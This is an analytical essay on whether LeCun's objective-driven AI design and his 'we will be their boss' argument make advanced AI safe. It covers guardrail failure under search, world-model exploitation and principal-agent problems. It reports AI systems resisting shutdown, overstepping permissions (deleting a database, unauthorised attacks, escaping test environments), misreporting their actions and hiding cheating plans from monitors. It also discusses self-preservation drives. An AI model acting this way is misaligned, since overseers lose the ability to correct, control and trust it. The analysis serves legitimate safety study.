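The design makes the first condition harder to meet than it looks. LeCun wants the configurator to tune perception to what matters for the task, because a machine can't keep track of everything. But much of the harm a machine can do is irrelevant to its task. The child matters to the soup delivery only as an obstacle, and a toy under the table doesn't matter at all. A guardrail can't protect something perception has discarded, so designers would have to decide which information the machine must always keep.

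Uncertainty also limits what the search can check. LeCun points out that if an unpredictable event can turn out in k ways at each step, the number of possible futures after t steps is kᵗ. With only two outcomes per step, 20 steps give more than a million futures. The machine can't check most of them, so it may miss a dangerous one.

The design also has a faster mode that skips the guardrails. Once the robot has planned a task many times, it trains a *policy module* to produce similar actions directly, without using its world model or its costs. The policy has learned from plans that passed the guardrails, but it only approximates them. So even if the robot is safe by construction when it plans, its safety in the faster mode might depend on how well the policy was trained. This mode falls short of what LeCun calls for in his lecture, which is systems that are safe by design and not by fine-tuning.

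### How a search finds the guardrail's mistakes

Suppose the actor considers a million plans, of which 10,000 are harmful. If the guardrail misses only one harmful plan in 1,000, ten harmful plans pass, along with the 990,000 harmless ones.

If the robot picked at random from the plans that pass the guardrail, the chance of a harmful one would be about 1 in 99,000. But the robot picks the plan that scores best on its objective. If harmful plans score better because they cut corners that safe plans don't, the robot will choose one of the ten harmful plans that passed and do harm, even though the guardrail catches 99.9% of harmful plans.

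Searching through more plans makes this worse. The table assumes that 1% of plans are harmful, that the guardrail's mistakes are independent, and that any harmful plan that gets past the guardrail scores better on the machine's objective than every safe plan.

| Plans considered | Harmful plans | Harmful plans expected to pass | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
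| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

To bring the last figure back down to 1%, the guardrail would have to miss no more than one harmful plan in a million. A guardrail that tests well in a weak machine may therefore fail in a stronger one that searches through more plans.

Errors in the world model cause trouble in the same way. Each plan's predicted cost is its true cost plus some error, and the plan with the lowest predicted cost is often one whose cost the model has underestimated. If all the plans were equally good and the errors followed a bell curve, the model would underestimate the cost of the chosen plan by about 3.2 standard deviations when choosing among 1,000 plans, and by about 4.9 when choosing among a million.

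LeCun's preferred method of search adds to the problem. He wants every module to be *differentiable*, which lets the actor calculate how a small change to each action would change the cost. It can then improve a plan gradually instead of trying many at random. This is efficient, but it can lead the actor straight to a plan whose cost is low only because of an error in the model or the guardrail.

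The example makes the pessimistic assumption that harmful plans take less effort than safe ones. For many tasks they don't, because harm interferes with the task, as when a robot burns a child and serves dinner late. The assumption is more realistic when harm saves effort and falls on people outside the task, as when a factory dumps its waste in a river.

### Remedies and what they cost

LeCun's lecture lists "planning with inaccurate world models" among the problems still to solve, so he knows that prediction errors can produce bad plans. One remedy is to penalise plans whose outcome is uncertain. Designers could train several world models separately and measure how much their predictions disagree. If U is the disagreement and λ sets the strength of the penalty, the robot would minimise

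predicted cost + λ × U.

This should remove many bad plans, but maybe not enough. If it removes nine of the ten harmful plans in the example, the robot chooses the tenth. The models may also give the same wrong answer if they learned from the same data.

Such a penalty also makes the machine less inventive. In a footnote to his criticism of LeCun's paper, the researcher Steven Byrnes warns that the obvious versions would cripple an AI's ability to learn new things and do research. The penalty would conflict with another part of LeCun's design, which lowers the intrinsic cost of new experiences to make the machine curious. Designers could make the machine curious in a laboratory and cautious elsewhere, but it would then be most cautious in the new situations where people most wanted its help.

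LeCun has also suggested planning for the worst case instead of the average. Suppose a fast route usually carries a penalty of 1, but one time in 200 the child runs into the robot and the penalty is 100. A slow route always carries a penalty of 2. The fast route's average penalty is about 1.5, so a robot that minimises the average takes it, while one that plans for the worst case takes the slow route. But almost anything a robot does could conceivably end badly, so a robot that considered every possibility might never pick up the pan.

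Another remedy is a second guardrail, either inside or outside the search. Suppose it also misses one harmful plan in 1,000, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Inside the search, it leaves a chance of about 1% that one of the ten harmful plans passes both guardrails and is chosen. Outside the search, it checks only the plan the robot has already chosen, so a harmful plan has one chance to pass instead of ten, and the risk falls to 0.1%. This advantage disappears if the robot can keep submitting plans until one passes, so it must stop when its plan is rejected, often leaving the job undone.

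Replanning after each action also helps, and LeCun's design already includes this. If the soup starts to slop, the robot can slow down. But replanning doesn't help when the first action does irreversible harm.

### What belongs in the intrinsic cost

These remedies all assume that somebody has written a guardrail worth protecting. LeCun describes the content of the intrinsic cost only briefly in his paper. A robot might have costs for pain, hunger and dangerous tools, and lower costs when it is among people or sees them happy. Byrnes (2023) argued in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that this is far too little for the part of the machine that determines its motives.

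He began with pain, hunger and curiosity. A robot that wants to avoid an empty battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. It may try to charm its owners or find a way to recharge without their permission. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons to seek control.

In their 2019 article, LeCun and Zador argued that AI has no drive to survive because it did not evolve. But Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists damage to the machine among the things that raise its intrinsic cost, along with breaking hard-coded rules of behaviour. The designers would then be building in a drive for self-preservation themselves. They could leave it out or make it weak, but a robot that doesn't try to avoid falls will need a lot of repairs.

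LeCun had not described the social part in detail, so Byrnes then guessed at a way to build it. People would watch videos recorded by the robot and answer five questions about each frame on a scale up to 10: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether it is in their company, whether they are praising it, whether they are experiencing joy, and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers would train a network to predict the answers, freeze it and put it into the intrinsic cost.

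In Byrnes's counterexample, the machine straps people to beds and gives them an endless supply of heroin, and they thank it. It scores 10 each for interaction, joy, company and praise, and 0 for pain. If the objective adds the first four scores and subtracts the last, with equal weights, the total is 40. An ordinary family dinner might score 8 for interaction, 7 for joy, 10 for company, 2 for praise and 1 for pain, a total of 26, which would rank it below the heroin.

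He identified two ways the machine could err in unfamiliar situations. The frozen network might misjudge scenes unlike those people had labelled, and the critic might misjudge the consequences of plans unlike any the machine had tried. The machine would also be searching for exactly the scenes and plans that produced mistakenly low costs. In a milder example, the machine discovers that certain textures in a film make the network wrongly report great happiness, so it tries to watch the film on a loop.

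The five questions are Byrnes's own, and he says LeCun may have meant something else, so the heroin example doesn't show that LeCun's design must fail. Designers could add a guardrail against restraining people, and someone would probably notice a weak robot watching strange films long before it could tie anyone to a bed. In his lecture, LeCun says his general answer to the alignment problem is trial and error, with tests in sandboxes. Byrnes doubts that patches would be enough, because researchers still don't know how to make a network reliable against inputs selected to fool it.

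Byrnes also worries about researchers leaving this problem until last, because it may take a long time to solve even with trial and error. They could then publish how to build powerful machines without knowing how to make them care about people. He compares this to breeding a new intelligent species and leaving its attitude to humanity for later. But he shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how advanced AI will work. He thinks a safe version is probably possible, since human brains sometimes produce kind people, and he encouraged LeCun to help look for it.

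### The advantage of a visible plan

The AI researcher Ivan Vendrov viewed the design more favorably. In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, Vendrov (2022) argued that a machine with a separate world model would be much easier to inspect, because its predictions would be in one place and its costs in another. If people could interpret the predicted states, they could check a plan for catastrophes before the machine carried it out. They would also know why the machine chose an action, because they could see which low-cost state it expected the action to produce.

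Being able to inspect a machine's plan would be a large advantage over inferring motives from a network that goes straight from input to action. That advantage depends on each module performing only its intended function. Vendrov warned that if engineers train all the modules together, the world model might learn to influence decisions as well as predict their results. The plan people inspect would then leave out some of the reasons behind it.

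A commenter on LeCun's essay thought that interpreting the predicted states would still be extraordinarily hard, though even harder in other designs. LeCun's world model works with abstract summaries instead of pictures or sentences, so somebody would have to interpret them, and a mistake could make a harmful plan look harmless.

Vendrov expected the machine's behaviour to emerge from simple drives interacting with a very capable world model, so designers could not predict from the drives alone whether it would be dangerous. He did not conclude that the machine would be safe by construction. Safety would depend more on how people used it, including how much power they gave it, how far ahead they let it plan and how carefully they checked the result.

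Vendrov also expected checking to get expensive. Engineers have a rule of thumb that each extra "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, costs ten times as much. By that rule, cutting the guardrail's misses from one in 1,000 to one in a million would cost 1,000 times as much, because it takes three more nines, and Vendrov thought the real increase might be steeper. A company that paid for this would be at a disadvantage against one that didn't, which is why he considered coordination between companies so important.

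### A fixed objective or a changeable one

LeCun argued in 2019 that people must be able to change a machine's objective whenever bad effects emerge. In 2022 he wrote that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, protected from both learning and "external modifications", to prevent the machine from drifting towards bad behaviour. This worry is sensible, because a machine that could retrain its own intrinsic cost might lower it by removing the penalty for harm.

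The critic partly reconciles the two positions. Dawid and LeCun write that changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. Someone could teach the robot that walking fast near children ends badly. But the critic mainly predicts the intrinsic cost, so it mostly learns about consequences, not values. If the intrinsic cost has no term for humiliation, a perfectly trained critic will predict no cost from humiliating someone. LeCun also allows the critic to represent learned sub-goals, which gives people more room to add new aims. Those aims would still compete with the hard-wired terms.

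The configurator, which sets the weights on the intrinsic costs, offers another way to change the machine. This makes the machine easier to correct but the guardrails less secure, because a hard-wired rule against burning people has no effect if the configurator sets the rule's weight to zero. LeCun noticed this danger and suggested allowing only simple adjustments, because complex ones might make the drives and guardrails difficult to control. He also called the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal, and did not explain how it would learn to divide a task into sub-goals.

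A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested a more natural reading, in which "immutable" means that the intrinsic cost changes only when engineers release a new version. They would revise it in a sandbox, then freeze it before deploying the machine. This fits LeCun's faith in trial and error. But a machine already in use may resist having its intrinsic cost replaced, for the same reason as Russell's coffee robot. The first version would therefore need a working guardrail against such resistance before anyone could rely on replacing its other guardrails.

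Even if the intrinsic cost function is frozen, what it measures might change. Byrnes pointed out in a comment that the function may take its input from the machine's internal summaries of the world, which change as the machine learns. Suppose a guardrail depends on a number that stands for "distance to the nearest child". If further learning makes that number stand for something else, the guardrail will still apply the same formula, but to the wrong quantity. Designers could freeze the summaries too, but the machine would then learn less.

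Calling guardrails "immutable" also doesn't stop owners from changing them. In his lecture, LeCun insists that AI platforms must be open source, and he expects everyone to share guardrails for safety. But anyone who can edit an open system's code can delete its guardrails. LeCun relies on his "AI police" to counter that.

### What world-model experiments have found

An early experiment shows how easily a machine can exploit a faulty world model. In *World Models* (2018), which LeCun cites, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a program to dodge fireballs in a video game. The program practised only inside a learned model of the game, where it found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all. These moves did not work in the real game.

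The researchers then made the model's predictions more random, which made its errors harder to exploit. The scores are the average number of time steps the program survived, out of a maximum of 2,100.

| Randomness setting | Survival in the model | Survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest randomness setting, the program was nearly perfect in the model but did slightly worse in the real game than a program that moved at random, which survived for 210 steps. Anyone who judged it by the model's predictions would have approved it. Adding randomness, a form of caution, helped up to a point, but too much made practice too hard and performance fell.

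More recent world models can control real robots. In June 2025, Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta, including LeCun, introduced V-JEPA 2. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then taught it the effects of actions using less than 62 hours of video from robot arms. They tested it on arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. A researcher gave the robot a picture of the goal, and it searched for actions whose predicted result looked most like the picture.

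The robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. When it only had to grasp the box, it succeeded in 25%. Planning each action took about 16 seconds. These are good results for a robot in an unfamiliar room, and they show that planning with a learned model works outside games, but they are far below the reliability that a guardrail against injury would need. The camera's position also affected the robot's estimate of direction, an example of a machine misjudging its surroundings.

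The experiment did not test guardrails, since the robot minimised only its distance from the goal. However, Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, partly because larger ones were rare in the model's training data. This limit applied directly to the robot's actions, so it did not depend on a correct prediction. It resembles the kind of restriction that Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

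In December 2025, LeCun, Arjun Parthasarathy and others reported that improving a plan step by step can lead a world model into errors by taking it into states unlike those in its training data. After they added such states to the training, the models performed as well as or better than a search method in about a tenth of the time. This supports LeCun's expectation that engineers will find and repair faults, though the tests covered only simulated tasks such as pushing a block or crossing a maze.

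In March 2026, Lucas Maes and colleagues, again including LeCun, presented LeWorldModel, a much smaller system that planned up to 48 times faster than some models built on large vision networks. Its prediction errors rose for physically implausible events. A machine could use such a signal to stop when something unexpected happens, but a guardrail needs the warning earlier, while the machine is still comparing plans.

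AMI Labs is now trying to develop world models commercially. Researchers could test whether guardrails hold by giving a planner both a task and a guardrail, then letting it search 1,000, 100,000 and a million plans. They would count how often its real actions broke the guardrail when it had predicted no violation. If these failures did not become more common as the search grew, LeCun's claim would look much stronger. If they did, guardrails would have to improve with every increase in the machine's planning ability. This would be a better test of guardrails than higher success rates at picking up cups, which would mainly show that the company's machines are more useful.

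### Submission and empathy

LeCun gave more detail about the guardrails in August 2025. Geoffrey Hinton had just proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even when it became smarter than them. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of objective-driven AI. He named submission to humans and empathy as the two main guardrails, and added that machines would need many simpler ones, such as "don't run people over". He compared these guardrails to the instincts that animals evolved, including the drive to look after their young.

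The simple rules are the most convincing part of the proposal. Engineers can measure the distance between a car and a pedestrian, and test a rule about it thousands of times. Byrnes could not work out how to write the empathy part, which requires the machine to judge what people feel and to distinguish contentment from gratitude caused by drugs.

Submission and empathy can also conflict. Suppose a father tells a care robot to lock his teenage daughter in her room for a week. Obeying would satisfy submission but not empathy. Under the weighted rule, the decision depends on weights that a designer chose long before. Under the strict rule, the robot may neither obey nor refuse. Designers could rank empathy above submission, but a machine that overrules people for their own good is hard to correct. If they rank submission first, the machine will obey cruel orders.

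Evolution doesn't offer much reassurance either, because parental care, though strong in many animals, is easy to exploit. A cuckoo chick can get a much smaller bird to feed it because the smaller bird responds to a gaping mouth in its nest. The instinct usually works well but fails when another creature has evolved to exploit it, much as a fixed guardrail can fail under a powerful search.

### Whether AI should have goals at all

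LeCun and Bengio disagreed in February 2026 about whether AI should have goals. A year earlier, Bengio and colleagues had proposed an alternative to AI with goals, called *Scientist AI*. It would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. If someone asked how likely a plan was to hurt people, it would give a probability and have no goal that depended on what they did next. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to build such a system.

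LeCun's design has much in common with Bengio's, since its world model, like Bengio's predictor, only makes predictions. LeCun connects that model to a cost module and an actor because he wants machines that can carry out tasks, and he thinks people can control those machines by choosing their objectives. Bengio would keep the predictor separate. It could answer scientific questions and veto another AI's plan when the estimated probability of harm was too high.

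The predictor Bengio proposes can't perform a task such as carrying soup by itself. People who want a robot to do that will still give it a goal, and that goal must be made safe. LeCun's research is therefore worth continuing even if Bengio's succeeds.

But Bengio's separation has an advantage, as the example with ten harmful plans shows. An independent veto has to judge only the plan the machine chooses, whereas a guardrail inside the search has to withstand every plan the machine tries. The advantage lasts as long as the machine can't be trained against the veto. If a company trained its next model on the plans that had passed, the model would learn which harmful plans the veto misses. The company would have a commercial reason to do this, because each rejected plan leaves a job unfinished.

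## Whether a smarter assistant keeps a human boss

LeCun wants submission to be a guardrail because he expects people to direct machines cleverer than they are. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that most people have no problem leading groups smarter than themselves, and that political, business and military leaders often have cleverer staff and advisers, according to Harrison Dupré in *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*. He asked why leading clever machines should feel any more threatening.

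He repeated the comparison at an Nvidia conference in March 2025. "We're going to be their boss", he said of future AI systems, including superintelligent ones (Shibu, 2025, *‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’*). He said that everyone would have a staff of such systems and that he likes working with people smarter than himself.

In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, LeCun expected scientists to treat AI as "a staff of diligent research assistants". He compared the relationship to that between an adviser and a PhD student, except that a PhD student is eventually supposed to become independent. By May 2026 he had extended the idea to all kinds of work. "Everyone is going to be a boss", he said in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, and people would need a sense of strategy more than skill in managing other people.

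Managers successfully direct experts, so a boss can keep her authority over someone smarter. But this is reassuring about machines only if whatever makes human staff follow orders also works on machines, or if something equally reliable replaces it.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun's main reason for expecting machines to follow orders is that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate. In another 2023 post, he wrote that confusing the two is the main fallacy in the debate about AI and human extinction. He argued that the smartest people mostly don't rule the others, and that many don't want to. He thought the drive to dominate came from evolving in groups with a hierarchy, as people, chimpanzees, baboons and wolves did. Orangutans are "pretty darn smart" but lack the drive, he wrote, because they are not a social species.

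On this view, a machine would want to dominate only if somebody built that drive into it. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports that LeCun also argued that designers would not make AI compete with people for resources or make survival its main goal. People would remain the "apex species", by which he means the one that sets the agenda, whether or not it is the smartest.

He is right that intelligence doesn't have to come with ambition. A chess program can beat the world champion without having any goal outside the game. But orangutans are a poor example of an animal without dominance. Adult males live mostly alone, yet they threaten and sometimes fight each other over females. Wanting the same thing is enough to bring them into conflict, even without a social hierarchy.

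The forum post *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans* replies that a machine with no drive to dominate might still take control as a means to another goal, just as the coffee robot would try to stay on. One commenter compared this to people poisoning ants in their homes, which they do effectively even though they have no instinct to do it and mostly don't enjoy it. Another participant, who had run several companies, said he had never wanted to dominate anyone but had wanted to achieve what he had promised his shareholders.

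Orangutans themselves illustrate the reply. People have cleared much of the orangutans' forest because they wanted the land for oil palms, and hardly any of them wanted to rule over orangutans.

The reply shows that a machine could be dangerous without a drive to dominate, but not that it will have goals that make taking control worthwhile. One participant partly defended LeCun, arguing that if engineers could define non-dominance precisely and make it the machine's overriding motive, no other goal could give the machine a reason to take over. Another participant objected that dominance usually results from a conflict between goals, so it isn't a motive that engineers can simply switch off. The definition would also be hard to write, because a machine that persuades its owner to approve everything it proposes never overrules her but still makes the decisions.

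Other critics attacked LeCun's claim that evolution had hard-wired people for "dominance or submission". They said that people had used similar ideas to justify slavery and colonialism. LeCun answered that hierarchies exist in human societies but that this doesn't make any of them natural or preordained. The political objection has little bearing on AI, since engineers could give a machine a drive to submit even if people had no such drive. The important question is whether engineers know how to do this, and the post said only that AI assistants "will simply have" the drive.

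### Why human staff obey

Clever employees have several reasons to follow a less clever boss. They want their wages, and the law punishes them if they steal. Most have also learned to keep promises and would be ashamed to cheat. The boss can fire them and can judge enough of their work to know when she should.

Much of this lies outside the employment contract. A manager who tells a buyer to get steel as cheaply as possible doesn't have to add "but don't steal it." *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, argues that contracts between people are usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete, and that law and custom fill the gaps. A machine's objective is incomplete in a similar way, so they propose research on AI that can fill the gaps as people do. If that research succeeded, LeCun's comparison would be much stronger.

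Staff may stop obeying when some of these reasons are missing. In 1995 the trader Nick Leeson bankrupted Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, by losing more than £800 million. He had hidden his losses in a secret account, and managers who didn't understand how he made his reported profits kept sending him money. He also ran the office that should have checked his trades. He had good reason to think that nobody would notice, so the risk of prison didn't stop him.

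Even staff who have been loyal for years may turn on a new boss. In the 1240s Sultan al-Salih of Egypt built up a guard of enslaved soldiers, called Mamluks, whom he trusted more than free troops. They served him until he died in 1249. In 1250 they killed his son, who had begun to promote his own men in their place. Mamluks then ruled Egypt for more than 250 years. The killing would have been hard to predict from their obedience to al-Salih, because he had never threatened to replace them.

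### A boss who cannot see everything

Economists call the general difficulty the *principal-agent problem*. A principal gives a task to an agent, who may have different aims and whose knowledge and actions the principal can't fully see. An agent in this sense is anyone, human or machine, who acts for someone else, so "boss" and "assistant" are clearer here. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) names a 1976 article by Michael Jensen and William Meckling as the classic paper on the problem. The resulting loss to the principal is called *agency loss*, which *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) defines as the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system does.

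Suppose an assistant can gain 4 by cheating on a piece of work. The boss checks a fraction q of the work, understands a fraction u of what she checks, and imposes a penalty F when she finds cheating. As with a fine for theft, this deters an assistant that cares only about its own gains and losses when

q × u × F > 4.

| The boss's method | Work checked | Share she understands | Penalty | Expected loss from cheating |
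|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is an expert | 10% | all | 50 | 5 |
| She understands a fifth | 10% | a fifth | 50 | 1 |
| She checks more | 50% | a fifth | 50 | 5 |
| She checks everything | 100% | a fifth | 50 | 10 |
| She raises the penalty | 10% | a fifth | 250 | 5 |

An expert boss can deter cheating by checking a tenth of the work. If the boss understands only a fifth of what she checks, the assistant's expected loss from cheating falls from 5 to 1, which is less than it gains by cheating. She can deter cheating again by checking five times as much work or making the penalty five times as large.

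These remedies assume that the assistant doesn't know which work the boss will understand. An assistant much smarter than the boss might know this very well. It could then cheat only on the work she can't follow, and its expected loss would be zero even if she checked everything.

But a boss doesn't always have to understand how her staff work. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is a correct answer. Where results are this easy to check, a boss can safely use an assistant far cleverer than herself.

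She may still not learn what else the assistant did to get the result. Kolt considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website in a few months. The user can check the bank balance in seconds, but it won't show whether the agent deceived customers or passed part of the job to another AI. Kolt also asks how often such an agent should have to ask for the user's consent.

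A boss can also lose control of decisions without anyone disobeying her. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever effectively makes the decision. Suppose a boss understands 20 of every 100 decisions and accepts her assistant's advice on the other 80, so that the assistant effectively makes those 80. If its advice suits her 95% of the time, 4 of them go against her interests without her noticing. LeCun would still call her the boss, because she sets the agenda. That is reasonable if the 4 bad decisions are minor and she can reverse them.

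As a manager, LeCun gives staff a lot of real authority. He told Manyika that breakthroughs require giving scientists "a very long leash", and that at FAIR he tried to hire the best people, point them in a good direction and get out of their way. Manyika asked whether people should eventually do the same with the best AI systems. LeCun answered that this would make sense only if researchers had already found all the main ideas, which he doubts. They did not discuss what would keep an AI with that much freedom from doing harm. In a research laboratory the risk is usually small, because scientists publish their results and other people test them.

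The economist Robin Hanson gives LeCun some support in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had imagined automated companies that "take the money and run", and eventually so many simultaneous failures that society could not recover. Hanson objected that this doesn't fit what economists know about agency failures. Agents whose work is hard to observe can earn extra income, called *agency rents*, and managing them can bring other costs. Clients of lawyers and surgeons, for example, may pay more than they would if they understood the work, but they seldom lose everything.

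This is good evidence about the assistants people have had so far. However, economists rarely model an assistant much more intelligent than its boss, and they usually assume that courts will enforce the contract. The owners of Barings also lost far more than a high salary. Hanson's argument therefore makes disaster seem less likely with AI that is moderately better than people, but it is much less reassuring about a system that courts and police could not control.

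### What takes the place of the penalty

Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI agents, because the agents act very fast and at very large scale, and people can't interpret their decisions. A fine or a dismissal also won't deter a machine unless its objective makes the penalty matter.

LeCun answers, as he did in the 2019 debate, that people can set the objective directly. According to Shibu, he expects designers to build superintelligence whose only aim is to carry out the tasks people give it. In the inequality, this would reduce the gain from cheating from 4 to 0, so the boss would no longer need a penalty. No employer can set a person's aims this way, because people always have lives outside work. A machine lacks many of the usual human reasons to cheat, such as a family to support or a career to protect.

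This would be an improvement on human staff if designers could do it. But developers mostly shape today's AI agents through training, where the boss's limited understanding can cause the same problem. Suppose an agent in training gets an extra reward of 4 when it finishes a task by taking a step it has no permission to take. The trainers check a tenth of its work, understand a fifth of what they check, and impose a penalty of 50 when they notice the step. The average penalty is therefore 1, so breaking the rules earns the agent 3 more on average than following them, and training tends to strengthen the habit.

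Training doesn't always produce exactly the behaviour that earns the most reward, and better tests would catch more of these steps. A hard-wired objective like the one LeCun proposes would not depend on trainers' ratings in this way, though designers would still have to write it correctly.

Incentives can also fail because the boss and the assistant expect different results from the same action. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies bosses who pay according to the outcome. Suppose careful work takes extra effort, and the assistant will do it only if it expects to earn at least 4 more. The boss believes that care raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%, so she offers a bonus of 12 for success, expecting care to earn the assistant an extra 0.4 × 12 = 4.8. But the assistant believes that care raises the chance only to 60%, so it expects to earn just 0.1 × 12 =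 1.2 more and works carelessly.

The paper's remedy is for the boss to try different contracts and infer the assistant's beliefs from its responses. This assumes that the boss knows how the world works and has a list of beliefs the assistant might hold. A superintelligent assistant would probably understand the world better than she does, and its actual beliefs might not be on her list.

It may also be unclear who "we" are when LeCun says that "we" will be the boss. A user gives an AI agent its tasks, but the developer trained it and may have given it other instructions, so an assistant that obeys its developer perfectly may still fail its user. Lee, in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, points out that the law on acting for others presumes that agents are human, and argues that it lacks the tools for AI agents as companies build and use them.

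### Whether agents stay within their instructions

Evidence from 2025 was mixed. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, gave OpenAI's o3 model some maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished. The model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7. Two researchers at Google DeepMind then found that it stopped interfering once the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems. This looks more like confusion over conflicting instructions than an attempt to avoid being shut down for its own sake.

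In July 2025, a programming agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, although he had clearly told it to change nothing without permission. It also wrongly reported that he could not restore the data.

In 2026 agents became more capable, and some strayed further from their instructions. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic and Meta also reported that their own models had tried to escape closed test environments.

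The institute later tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. In simulated exercises, the model carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 had not done so at all in a smaller set of tests. In some tests, GPT-6 Astra went ahead even after the testers told it that anything not listed as permitted was out of bounds. Its reasoning sometimes stated that an action was outside the limits, but it took the action anyway on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

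The testers had run the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it may have behaved differently because it treated the test as a possible simulation. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often it breaks rules in ordinary use. However, the more capable assistant went beyond its instructions more often than the model before it, which is the opposite of what LeCun's comparison requires.

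OpenAI's decision to scrap the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, gives both sides some support. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026. Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, including by failing to report accurately which actions it had taken, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

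The decision supports LeCun in that the boss was able to judge the assistant and refuse to hire it. OpenAI found the faults before the public could use the model and, despite commercial pressure, gave up a release it had expected within weeks. But keeping the model from customers is a narrower decision than never running it. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* points out that many of the agents in the security incidents known by then were internal models that OpenAI had never planned to release.

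The reason for the faults is a bigger problem for LeCun's argument than the faults themselves. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that developers face a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor and could finish harder tasks without help, but it stayed within its limits less reliably. LeCun expects builders to make AI safe in the course of making it useful, but this model became less obedient as it became more useful. OpenAI may still find a better way to train it.

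AI companies do have one large advantage over human bosses, who can't read everything their staff write and think at work. OpenAI monitors the complete record of every internal run of GPT-6 Astra and similar models, including the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. It also blocks internal use of a model until the model has undergone alignment tests. In the earlier example, a boss who checked everything but understood only a fifth of it still raised the expected loss from cheating to 10, well above the gain.

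Speed reduces this advantage. When an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions that September, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The written reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model for writing down its plans to cheat could teach it to leave the plans out and still cheat.

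### Bosses who know less than their auditors

Researchers could test the comparison before superintelligence exists by asking people with no training in accounting to supervise AI agents that prepare company accounts. Experienced accountants would then examine a random sample of the finished work, together with complete records of what the agents did. They would count the steps that went beyond an agent's permission and note which ones the agent had reported to its boss. Some jobs would have to give the agent good reason to believe nobody would check. The accountants would also have to make sure the agent wasn't staying within its limits by giving up on difficult work.

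The researchers would then repeat the test with more capable agents and equally inexperienced bosses, which would widen the gap in ability. LeCun's comparison would look much stronger if violations stayed rare and the agents reported them even when they didn't expect to be checked. If violations or false reports became more common as the gap widened, his experience of managing clever people would be a poor guide to managing AI agents.

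Unreported violations deserve the most attention. Suppose one agent breaks its limits in 20 of 1,000 jobs and reports 18 of those violations, while a newer agent does so in 10 and reports 2. The newer agent breaks its limits half as often, but its boss is unaware of eight violations, compared with two for the older agent.

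## Whether the argument covers language models

LeCun calls AI safety a manageable engineering task, but he thinks that nobody can make language models reliably safe. In his 2024 Harvard lecture, he described them as "not controllable" and said that only a major redesign could fix this. Nearly all of today's AI agents are language models connected to tools.

He can hold both views because they concern different machines. He expects language models to stay too limited to threaten humanity, and he expects the machines that could threaten it to have a controllable design, such as his own objective-driven AI. His reassurance therefore depends on language models not becoming dangerous before that design works.

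### Why he thinks nobody can control them

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, which is called *autoregressive* generation. LeCun's kitchen robot would predict the results of a whole plan and reject it if it broke a guardrail. A pure language model picks each token before it has produced the rest of the answer, so it cannot check the complete answer first.

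Developers instead steer a language model by training it further on examples of good and bad answers. In their 2026 conversation, LeCun and Manyika discuss LeCun's view that this will always leave gaps, because people can ask an infinite number of questions and trainers can cover only the common ones. On the "long tail" of other prompts, a system that seemed clever may suddenly produce nonsense.

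The same gap affects safety. Trainers might teach a model to refuse every request for a poison recipe that they can think of, and then somebody asks for a play in which a chemist trains an apprentice. Repeating his call for safety by design in Paris in February 2025, LeCun named language models as the systems that rely on fine-tuning instead, according to a transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*

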